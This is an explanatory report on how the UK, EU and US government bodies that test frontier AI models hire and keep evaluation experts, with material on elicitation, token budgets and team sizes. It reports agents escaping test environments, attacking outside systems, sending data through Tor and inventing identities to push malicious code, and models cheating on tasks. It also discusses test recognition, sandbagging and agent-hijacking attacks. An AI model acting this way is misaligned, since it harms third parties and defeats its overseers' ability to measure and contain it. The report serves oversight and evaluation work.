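# Government Capacity to Hire and Keep Frontier AI Evaluation Experts

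## Why governments test frontier AI models, and which bodies do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next. Companies in the United States and China, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test these models. AI companies also want the researchers and engineers who can do this testing, and can pay them far more, so a government's ability to examine AI depends heavily on whether it can hire and keep a fairly small number of specialists.

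Most of the work is capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, especially dangerous things such as helping with a cyberattack. In a typical cyber evaluation, testers give the model flawed software and some tools, and record whether it finds the flaw and writes code to exploit it. Testers also evaluate safeguards by attacking the protections a developer has put around a model and seeing how much effort it takes to get past them. A low score on a capability test is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Bringing out a model's abilities, known as elicitation, is a skill in itself.

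Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. The timing matters because the developer can still fix a problem or hold the model back. That chance disappears once a company publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. But a government can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees or the law obliges it to. Otherwise officials must wait until the model is public, as US government testers did in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model on NIST's list of the systems it has assessed. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the American standards agency.)

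### The case for public testers

Developers test their own models and publish some of the results. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the first state body for advanced AI safety, explained why the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would not rely on those results alone. DSIT argued that developers followed no common standard of quality in their safety research, and that most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, where nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests need very sensitive knowledge about weapons or national security, which only a government holds. Ministers who want to regulate AI also have to understand it better than they did in 2023.

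The argument about verification has held up best. A company that sells a model has a commercial interest in the test result, and an outsider who reads only the summary cannot tell a careful evaluation from a hasty one. The argument from secret knowledge is also sound, but it does not follow that one civilian institute should do all the testing. In the United States, NIST's centre leads only the unclassified evaluations and works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on the classified ones.

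Security incidents in the summer of 2026 gave governments a further reason to test frontier models. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cyber evaluation. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the test infrastructure, reached the internet and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to the benchmark. *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, in eWeek, reported this and a similar case at Meta, where a misconfigured test run by an outside security firm let a model onto the internet. Companies' own testing can go wrong, and no rule in Britain requires them to report it when it does. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons committee that covers business and science, counted the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in British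 AI safety policy.

DSIT said its institute would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. It acknowledged that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do, and it put testers' tendency to underestimate models on the institute's research agenda. A government test therefore provides evidence for a decision that someone else makes. Who makes it, and whether anyone can force a company to act on the evidence, differs considerably between the UK, the EU and the US.

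### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government launched in 2023. It took its present form that November, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and DSIT called it the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and narrowed its job. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a Commons committee that AISI would concentrate on security risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would leave bias and freedom of speech to others, although the founding paper had listed biased outputs and effects on democracy among its first priorities. Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

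In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported on its website that it had £66 million in funding per financial year and priority access to the government's supercomputers. The website still lists AISI as part of DSIT, but Whitehall departments have been reorganised. By September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, held posts in the Cabinet Office and in a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Cabinet Office now announces much of AISI's news.

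AISI has no statutory powers, so it tests by agreement and cannot make a company hand over a model, disclose an incident or delay a release. Ministers have moved back and forth on whether to change this. The government once promised a parliamentary committee that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, though the stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, as SCL reported in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should handle most AI at the point of use, and did not commit either way. A year later Narayan told MPs that legislation could eventually form part of the approach, and added that AISI already had early access to recent models from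 the main developers.

In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the companies restored access after 17 days and concludes that AISI can no longer take its privileged position for granted. On 12 October the Cabinet Office confirmed in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the newest models, after talks with the developers and the US government.

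In its November report, the Commons committee treated the voluntary system as a weakness and listed the lack of statutory access to models second among the ten gaps it identified. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about how safe a model is. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing in early December. He argued that frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone, as Business Quarter reported in *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

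Both sides can cite the September episode. It showed that goodwill can vanish within days for reasons unrelated to AISI. But the obstacle was a request from the American government to American companies, and a British statute probably would not have overridden it. A law would help most in the ordinary case, where a company wants to sell in Britain and would prefer not to be examined first.

AISI has no legal powers, so it has to persuade companies to work with it. Its staff offer to help developers with safety decisions in return for access to their models. The committee credited the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. The two are hard to separate, since a company has little reason to open an unreleased model to testers who would learn less from it than its own engineers.

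### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up the AI Office inside its own administration by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the EU's AI Act came into force. The Office has a wider remit than the other two bodies. It enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, promotes the use of AI in industry, manages research programmes and represents the Commission abroad. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. One of them, the AI Safety unit, deals with the risks of the most advanced models, while others cover robotics, health and innovation policy.

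Its legal position is the reverse of AISI's. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to enforce the Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, a change that Euronews, in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), thought made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. Four articles of the Act carry the main powers:

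- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. It may use its own staff or appoint independent experts.
- Article 93 lets it require changes, from bringing the model into line with the Act up to restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.
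- Article 101 lets it fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the larger figure once turnover passes €500 million.

The fines also apply to a provider that refuses to let the Commission evaluate its model, whereas in Britain a company can decline without being fined. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes the Office as the only authority in the Union that supervises providers of these models. National regulators will not take over if the Office lacks the staff to act.

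Each of these powers requires technical staff who know which documents to request and can spot what is missing from them. An evaluation under Article 92 could lead to a fine or a withdrawal order, so its methods must also withstand challenges from a company whose engineers know the model far better than any official does. The Office may have to defend its findings in court, whereas AISI can share tentative findings with a developer in confidence.

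### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. Under President Biden it tested new models with their developers and worked on standards. It narrowly escaped deep cuts in early 2025, according to Axios in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it under a different name from the one in that headline, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

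The centre has since changed its name again. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that agencies have followed the order unevenly. NIST complied, and its website now calls the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre did most of its published testing as CAISI, which remains the more convenient name.

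CAISI reports directly to NIST's director and is the main point of contact between AI companies and the federal government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for national security risks, concentrating on what NIST calls demonstrable ones: cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST also gives it work that AISI and the AI Office do not have: comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors in foreign models, and representing US interests against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, the centre received seventeen tasks under the president's AI Action Plan, and companies voluntarily bring it their most capable models for testing before release.

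More companies joined in May 2026, when CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had updated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June announced a voluntary process through which companies would share models with the government 30 days before wider release, and it ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime. Within weeks, the Commerce Department had issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the White House had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its own. OpenAI's executives said at the time that the promised voluntary framework did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that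 a limited rollout was not the company's preferred long-term approach, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

In August officials met technology companies to finalise a security review for closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how CAISI and other agencies divide the reviewing. CAISI has no more formal power over companies than AISI has, but the US government has used export controls to take a model off the market, which gives companies good reason to take CAISI's invitation seriously.

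Other countries have built similar bodies. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted ten besides Britain, including France and Japan. Canada has had an AI Safety Institute since 2024.

### What capacity depends on

All three bodies need people who can test frontier models well, but for different reasons. AISI's expertise helps it get access to models. The AI Office has access by law and needs the staff to use it. If the 30-day window in the June order becomes the American norm, CAISI or another agency will have a month to test each new model a company brings. It is unclear whether public bodies can recruit and keep enough of these specialists while AI companies compete for them.

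Headcount alone does not determine a government's capacity to test AI models. Suppose a unit has 40 technical posts, ten people leave each year, and each replacement takes six months to arrive. On average, five posts are empty, and many of the remaining staff are still learning the job. Halving either the departures or the delay would fill two or three of those posts without a larger budget. A government that hires well but loses people quickly may therefore end up with less capacity than one that hires slowly and keeps them. Contractors, outside testing organisations and automated tools can take on some of the work, but only as much as permanent staff can specify and check, so a government that relies on them still needs enough experts of its own.

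## What skills it takes to find out what a frontier model can do

A capability evaluation turns a concern about a model into tasks the model can attempt, then uses the results to judge how serious the concern is. For example, a government might want to know, before a new model is released, whether it would help a small criminal gang break into a hospital's computer network. Answering this question takes seven steps, from describing the threat to interpreting the score, and requires several kinds of experts who seldom work in the same office.

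### From a threat to a task

An evaluation team first has to work out who might do the harm, by what route, and what holds them back now, which evaluators call a threat model. For example, a gang attacking a hospital can already buy stolen passwords, so a model that writes better phishing emails may change little. But the gang may lack anyone who can get from one infected laptop to the server that holds the patient records, and in that case this is the ability to test. Building a threat model takes someone who has broken into networks for a living or investigated people who do. Teams without such a person tend to test whatever is easy to test. The quickest method is a quiz, in which evaluators put hundreds of questions to the model and score the answers automatically, as AISI described it in 2024. A quiz can show that the model knows what the techniques are, but not that it could keep up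 an intrusion for hours.

Next the team designs tasks that a computer can run and check. Cyber evaluators mostly use two formats. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must exploit a software flaw to recover a secret string. In a cyber range, it faces a simulated network and must chain many steps together. One such range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). Building ranges takes software engineers as well as hackers, because the tasks must work every time and be new enough that their solutions were not in the model's training data.

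Even experienced teams make mistakes when setting up evaluation tasks. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an evaluation of seven models on two ranges in which the prompt wrongly implied, in some runs, that no solution existed within the rules. Evaluators can learn nothing about a model from its failure on such a task. To prevent such mistakes, someone has to check that the intended route works before giving the model the task.

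### Building the agent and drawing out its ability

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs an agent scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory. The scaffold sends the model the task, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output, and repeats this until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. It also has to manage what the model can see, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and an intrusion attempt can generate far more. Some scaffolds save notes to a file, and others summarise the earlier steps.

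Writing a scaffold takes engineers who know how current models behave with tools. An inexperienced team's scaffold can cut long outputs short or stop a password search after thirty seconds, and the team then blames the model for the failure. Better scaffolding consistently raised cyber scores in AISI's testing up to late 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. However, when AISI ran cyber tasks with the security firm Irregular and published the results in March 2026, it could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

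The main part of elicitation begins when the agent runs properly but still fails the task. A research engineer reads the transcript, the full record of the model's messages and commands, to find out why. The model may have refused, given up early, misread a tool's output or forgotten something it found earlier. Depending on the cause, the engineer might change the prompt, add a tool, allow more time or give the model a little more training on similar tasks. Fixing refusals often requires the developer's help. AISI's arrangement with developers lets it switch off the filters that block cyber misuse, which a determined attacker would try to get around.

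The most common error is to stop at the first setup that runs smoothly, which can understate what the model can do. Evaluators can also inflate the final score by tuning the agent on the same tasks that produce it, so good teams tune on one set of tasks and measure on another.

### Runs, scores and what they mean

Models respond with some randomness, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Someone with statistical training must decide how many runs each task needs and how much uncertainty to report. An untrained team runs each task once, or reports the best of several runs as typical. Running every task the same number of times is also wasteful. In 2026 AISI released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps running tests where results are uncertain and stops where the estimates have settled.

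A model passes a capture-the-flag task by recovering a hidden string, but it can do this by a route the designers never intended, such as finding the answer in a file they left accessible by mistake. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A team that counts such passes as successes will overstate the model's ability. In open-ended tasks, each answer needs expert grading. Many teams use another language model as the grader, and they need to check a sample of its marks against those of human experts.

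The last step is judging risk from the score, which takes people who understand both the test and the threat. A model that completes a cyber range has beaten a simulated network, which may lack the alarms and staff of a real hospital. In late 2024 AISI published a template for a structured argument in the other direction, that a model lacks offensive cyber ability. For such an argument to hold, the tasks must cover the threat, failure on them must imply failure outside the laboratory, and the testers must have come close to the model's best performance, which is where most of the doubt lies.

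### Why weak elicitation reassures falsely

A model that passes a test without cheating can do the task, but a failure may be due only to the team, its scaffold or its budget. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what a skilled, well-resourced user could get from the same model. If a team gets a model to solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and such a user could get it to solve 60%, the gap is 40 percentage points.

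Nobody can directly measure the gap between a model's test score and the best score anyone could get from it, because that best score is unknown. Evaluators estimate the gap by working harder on the same model and seeing how much the score changes. A weak team has no such comparison and reports a low score, which officials take as good news. Nobody then has a reason to look again until a user finds the ability after release. A public body that loses its best elicitation engineers may therefore get more reassuring results, with no sign in them that its testing has become worse.

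As governments began testing models, researchers were estimating how much a model can improve after its main training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for doing this: prompts, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and methods of creating better data for further training. They compared the techniques by estimating how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a tool lifts a score from 40% to 50%, and reaching 50% without it would take a model trained with ten times the computation, the tool is worth a factor of ten. Most of the techniques came out above five and some above twenty, while any extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original run. People can keep finding such gains long after release, so a test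 at release has to leave a margin for improvements not yet invented.

In its 2024 guidance on capability elicitation, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates models, advised evaluators to improve the agent on practice tasks, read the failures that remained, and separate real limits of the model from spurious failures, such as refusals and broken tools, that somebody could plausibly fix. METR also measured how much such improvements helped. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 after its first version improved the performance of METR's agent about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 had, whereas METR's own scaffold work produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. This suggests that skilled outsiders cannot always bring out a model's full abilities by themselves, because some of the largest gains come from training, which usually needs the developer.

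### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

A January 2025 US experiment shows what skilled testers add. CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, studied agent hijacking, an attack in which somebody plants instructions in an email or file that an AI agent will read. Its testers first tried a public set of attacks on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as it did simulated office tasks, and the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. After specialists wrote new attacks for this particular model, the best succeeded 81% of the time. A team that used only the published attacks would have concluded that the model was fairly robust. Trying each attack 25 times also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The experiment measured how easily outsiders could misdirect a model, not how well it performs tasks, but unskilled testers can underestimate a model's capabilities in the same way.

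Evaluators limit an agent's computation by capping the number of tokens it may use on a task. A token is a chunk of text, often part of a word. AISI's July 2026 briefing describes how performance changed as the institute's Science of Evaluation team raised the cap in stages on tests of cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and health care. Agents solved about 8% of the narrow cyber tasks only when allowed 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks required 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

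The effect looks even larger when measured as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models on AISI's cyber tasks, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. An official who saw only the lower-cap result would think the models could do about two hours of skilled work, when they could do nearly two working days' worth.

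Newer models gain more from a large token allowance than older ones, so a fixed cap also hides some of the progress between generations. Using the cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the cyber time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI's estimate in November 2025 had been 8 months. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models of the past year was about 60% steeper than with the lower cap.

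More tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit. On a health-care benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token allowance. AISI tested the link between human working time and tokens only in cyber and software tasks, where tasks that take a person an hour used millions of tokens and week-long tasks used billions. Today's petty criminals are unlikely to pay for 50 million tokens per attempt, but a state-backed group could, and AISI notes that falling prices will bring large allowances within wider reach. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted AISI's remark that the most informative evaluations may be expensive. Governments need money for computing as well as salaries, and staff who know when a longer run is worth paying for.

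By October AISI saw gaps well beyond test budgets. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it argued that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the strongest systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, during model development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described the paper as guidance on gaps in both training and evaluation. AISI offered it as a contribution to industry standards and did not seek to impose requirements.

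If risks arise during development, a test in the last weeks before release comes too late for some of them. Evaluators would then have to examine unfinished models and judge a company's internal monitoring. That takes people who know how a frontier developer trains its models, and most of them work for the developers. Smaller institutes can at least borrow methods. In July 2026 the ten members of an international network of institutes completed their first joint guidance on evaluation, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

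### A worked example

In a hypothetical task from the hospital evaluation, the agent must exploit a flaw in a records server, and three teams test the same model on it. The success rates per attempt in the table are invented for illustration, and the other columns are calculated from them. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

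| Setup | Success per attempt | At least one success in 3 attempts | At least one success in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only, 2.5 million tokens | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| Debugger and notes file added, 2.5 million tokens | 6% | 17% | 46% |
| Debugger and notes file, 50 million tokens | 30% | 66% | 97% |

The first team runs the task three times, so it has a 94% chance of seeing no successes and may well report that the model cannot do the task. An attacker using the same model with the third setup and ten attempts would almost certainly succeed.

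A statistician could have warned the first team that zero successes in three attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 63%. Ten failures in a row lower that upper limit to 26%, and thirty lower it to about 10%. But even thirty failures would describe only the setup the team used, because running a weak agent more times measures it more precisely without making it stronger.

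Deciding how to use the tokens also takes judgement. With the debugger and notes file, 50 million tokens allow either one long attempt, with a 30% chance of success, or twenty short ones, with a 71% chance that at least one succeeds. Short attempts are the better choice here, but on a task like The Last Ones, which no model finished on fewer than 30 million tokens, all twenty would presumably fail. A team needs somebody who can tell from a task and the transcripts whether to make one long attempt or many short ones.

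The figure for ten attempts suits hacking better than some other dangers. An intruder knows when an attempt has worked, although failed attempts may set off an alarm. Someone who asks a model for ten recipes for a toxin may not be able to tell which one is right, so the success rate of a single answer is closer to the real risk. Repeated attempts also use more tokens. Ten attempts at 50 million tokens each come to 500 million per task, and a suite of 78 tasks, the number of cyber tasks in AISI's analysis of token needs, would use 39 billion for each model.

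### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model performs in a test as it would elsewhere, which has become harder to take for granted. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group 0.92. Agents can also investigate their surroundings. In April 2026 AISI ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on its own research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

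Tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will deceive its user, suffer most when the model recognises that it is being tested, because good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of how the model behaves unobserved. Capability scores are affected only if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. According to techUK's December 2025 summary of AISI's position, some models could sandbag when testers prompted them to, but AISI had detected none doing so intentionally in its testing runs. AISI also said its detection methods might become less effective as models improve.

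Finding no sandbagging is reassuring only if the methods would catch it, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor and colleagues, describes a 2025 exercise in which one group of researchers trained models to hide their abilities under certain conditions, and a second group tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training the suspect models on a single correct demonstration of the task restored their full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove concealment. The technique is still somewhat useful for measuring ability, since an evaluator mainly wants the full score, whatever held it back. It requires access to train the model and staff who can do so. Those staff also have to make test environments realistic enough that the model does not treat them as tests.

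### Models that leave the test

The other new demand on evaluators is containing the models they test. OpenAI's models broke out of a cyber evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had also gone beyond the bounds of their tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November that AI agents had broken out of test environments, reached government systems and bypassed safeguards.

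AISI had a different kind of incident. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. One agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project and had invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence that they caused harm. None of the agents had escaped from the sandbox, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

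AISI allowed that access to elicit what the model could do. A real attacker has the internet and tries to get round the developer's filters, so AISI left the internet on and switched the filters off. Most of the settings that narrow the elicitation gap also make a misbehaving agent more dangerous, and a large token allowance adds to the danger by giving the agent longer to look for other ways through. AISI acknowledged that it had once judged the risk acceptable and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its general monitoring caught the traffic afterwards, but it had no system that watched the evaluation as it ran.

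To run tests that are both realistic and safe, evaluators need engineers who can restrict an agent to particular network addresses, monitor thousands of commands in real time, and stop a run automatically. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Several of its teams worked on the repairs with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and it could resume most evaluation activity only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Poor security can use up weeks of scarce experts' time at a public body, which may also lose access to models. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said in August that it would review its procedures for outside testing after AISI and Irregular reported that its models had exceeded test boundaries.

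AISI was already looking for such people. In *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a job advertisement that closed nine days before the incident, it sought a software engineer to examine new evaluation pipelines for weaknesses, isolate environments and write procedures for detecting and handling attacks. It wanted strong engineers who think like attackers and know cloud computing, but did not insist on a career in security. It expected them to deepen their security skills on the job and to spend at least the first year on the security of the platform and its software.

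### The smallest credible team

The estimate below is of the fewest people who could cover one risk area, cyber capability. It combines the seven steps with the security advertisement and AISI's advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed at the end of August 2026. It does not describe any existing team.

| Role | People (estimate) | Main work |
|---|---|---|
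| Offensive security specialist | 2 | Threat model, tasks and ranges, reading transcripts, judging the risk |
| Research engineer | 2 | Scaffold, elicitation, further training of models |
| Evaluation scientist | 1 | Number of runs, statistics, checks on scoring |
| Infrastructure engineer | 1 | Computing platform, model access, storage of results |
| Security engineer | 1 | Isolation, network controls, live monitoring |
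| Technical programme manager | 1 | Scope, schedule, contact with developers and agencies |

AISI wants a programme manager who can set the scope of technical projects, remove obstacles and talk to other parts of government on a technical level. The manager must be fluent enough to talk constantly with machine learning researchers, but need not be one. Cutting this post, which may look like the easiest to cut, would leave its work to the research engineers, and elicitation would suffer.

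Two roles have two people each because their work depends most on judgement, and because one illness or resignation should not halt a test that may last only a month. The other four roles have no backup. A month is too short to build good ranges from nothing, so the team has to spend most of the year preparing for models it has not yet seen. A team of ten to twelve would be more comfortable. A team of five or six could probably run other people's tests competently without being able to tell whether a low score reflected the model's real ability.

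The figure of eight also depends on the team being able to build on existing software. In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the five layers of the evaluation platform it had spent two years building, which other organisations can use as a model for their own. A new institute that adapts this work might manage with one infrastructure engineer, while an institute starting from scratch would need several.

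Adding a second risk area would take about five more people, for a total of thirteen. This is fewer than the first area needed because the two areas can share the evaluation scientist and both engineers for infrastructure and security. The new specialists would come from a different profession. For example, a team that tests whether a model could help someone make a pathogen needs biologists with laboratory experience, and the two hackers could not do that work.

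## How many evaluators each government body has

Published staff numbers for government evaluators often look contradictory because they count different groups of people. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star in May 2026, put AISI at roughly 100 employees. Nine months earlier, AISI had said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI is unlikely to have lost 150 people since then, so the figure of 100 almost certainly refers to technical staff alone. AISI has far more people working on frontier models than the EU AI Office, even though 100 looks smaller than the Office's total of 145.

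### What the numbers count

Four different numbers appear in the debate:

- Total headcount covers everybody on the staff, including lawyers, press officers and, at the AI Office, people who promote the use of AI in industry.
- The staff of the safety unit include the lawyers and policy officers who sit in it. This count matters mainly for the AI Office, since the whole of AISI works on advanced models.
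- Technical staff are the researchers and engineers. AISI's count also takes in people who study how to make models safer and may rarely test one.
- The people who run evaluations are the technical staff who spend their time building tests, bringing out models' abilities and interpreting the results. None of the three bodies regularly publishes this number, although it is the one that matters most for testing.

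The number of posts can also differ from the number of staff. A budget can authorise a post that stays empty for a year, and newspapers sometimes report planned posts as if they were filled. Government bodies seldom explain whether their headcounts include people on loan from elsewhere.

### AISI

The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* noted in 2024 that the British institute had hired over 50 years' worth of technical experience from frontier laboratories less than three months after its founding. That figure is useful for judging quality, but it doesn't show how many people the institute hired, since five people with ten years each would produce the same total as fifty people with one year each.

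Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that the institute seemed to have over 150 staff by December 2024. The next and latest available total is about 250 in August 2025, of whom 36% were technical staff. Most of the others work on policy, operations and strategy, and some do work that testing depends on, such as negotiating access to models or passing findings to the security agencies.

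In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported "100+" technical staff and did not publish a total headcount. That suggests its technical staff grew by ten or more in roughly a year, though growth may have been faster because "100+" is a minimum. Earlier, the institute as a whole had added about 100 people in eight months. AISI grew much faster than the AI Office in its first two years, partly because it could hire foreigners and avoid much of the usual civil service procedure.

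Not all of the technical staff run evaluations. AISI's research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Alignment research studies whether models behave as their developers intend, and control research studies how to oversee models that do not. Both include work on solutions as well as tests. If AISI spread 100 technical staff evenly across these seven areas, each would have about fourteen, slightly more than the ten to twelve people who would make a comfortable cyber team. The real split is surely uneven, and AISI has other areas too, so some teams are probably close to the minimum of eight.

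### The AI Office

The Commission announced in May 2024 that its new AI Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Six months after that date, Voss counted about 85, of whom around 30 worked specifically on implementing the AI Act. Transformer reported that the Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year.

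The European Commission's AI Office took about two years to reach the size that the Commission had promised for its first day. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). On 30 July a Commission official gave the most detailed count, a total of 145 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

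The total is a poor measure of enforcement staffing, because most of the Office's units do other work. On 30 July the AI Safety unit had 38 people and the regulation and compliance unit had 34, together half the staff. If the 30 people Voss counted in 2024 correspond roughly to the same two units, their combined staff more than doubled in nineteen months.

Four sources give different sizes for the AI Safety unit within about four months. Virkkunen's reply in June gave over 40. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36, and two days later the Commission official gave 38. In late September the New York Times gave about 40, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) repeated that figure. None of them explains the differences. People may have left or joined over the summer, or the higher figures may include vacant posts or people on loan,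 but these are guesses. The figure of 38 is the safest to use because it comes with a total and a count for another unit from the same day.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. That is close to the size of each unit, but only about half their combined size.

The number 38 also appears in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), which reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the Office with 38 additional people who would begin monitoring AI companies. The Commission official had told Soares a day earlier that these were proposed posts that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so they should not be counted as current staff. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had reported a plan for 53 extra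 staff, partly to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision. The plans for 35, 53 and 38 people may overlap, so adding them together would probably overstate how many people the Office plans to add.

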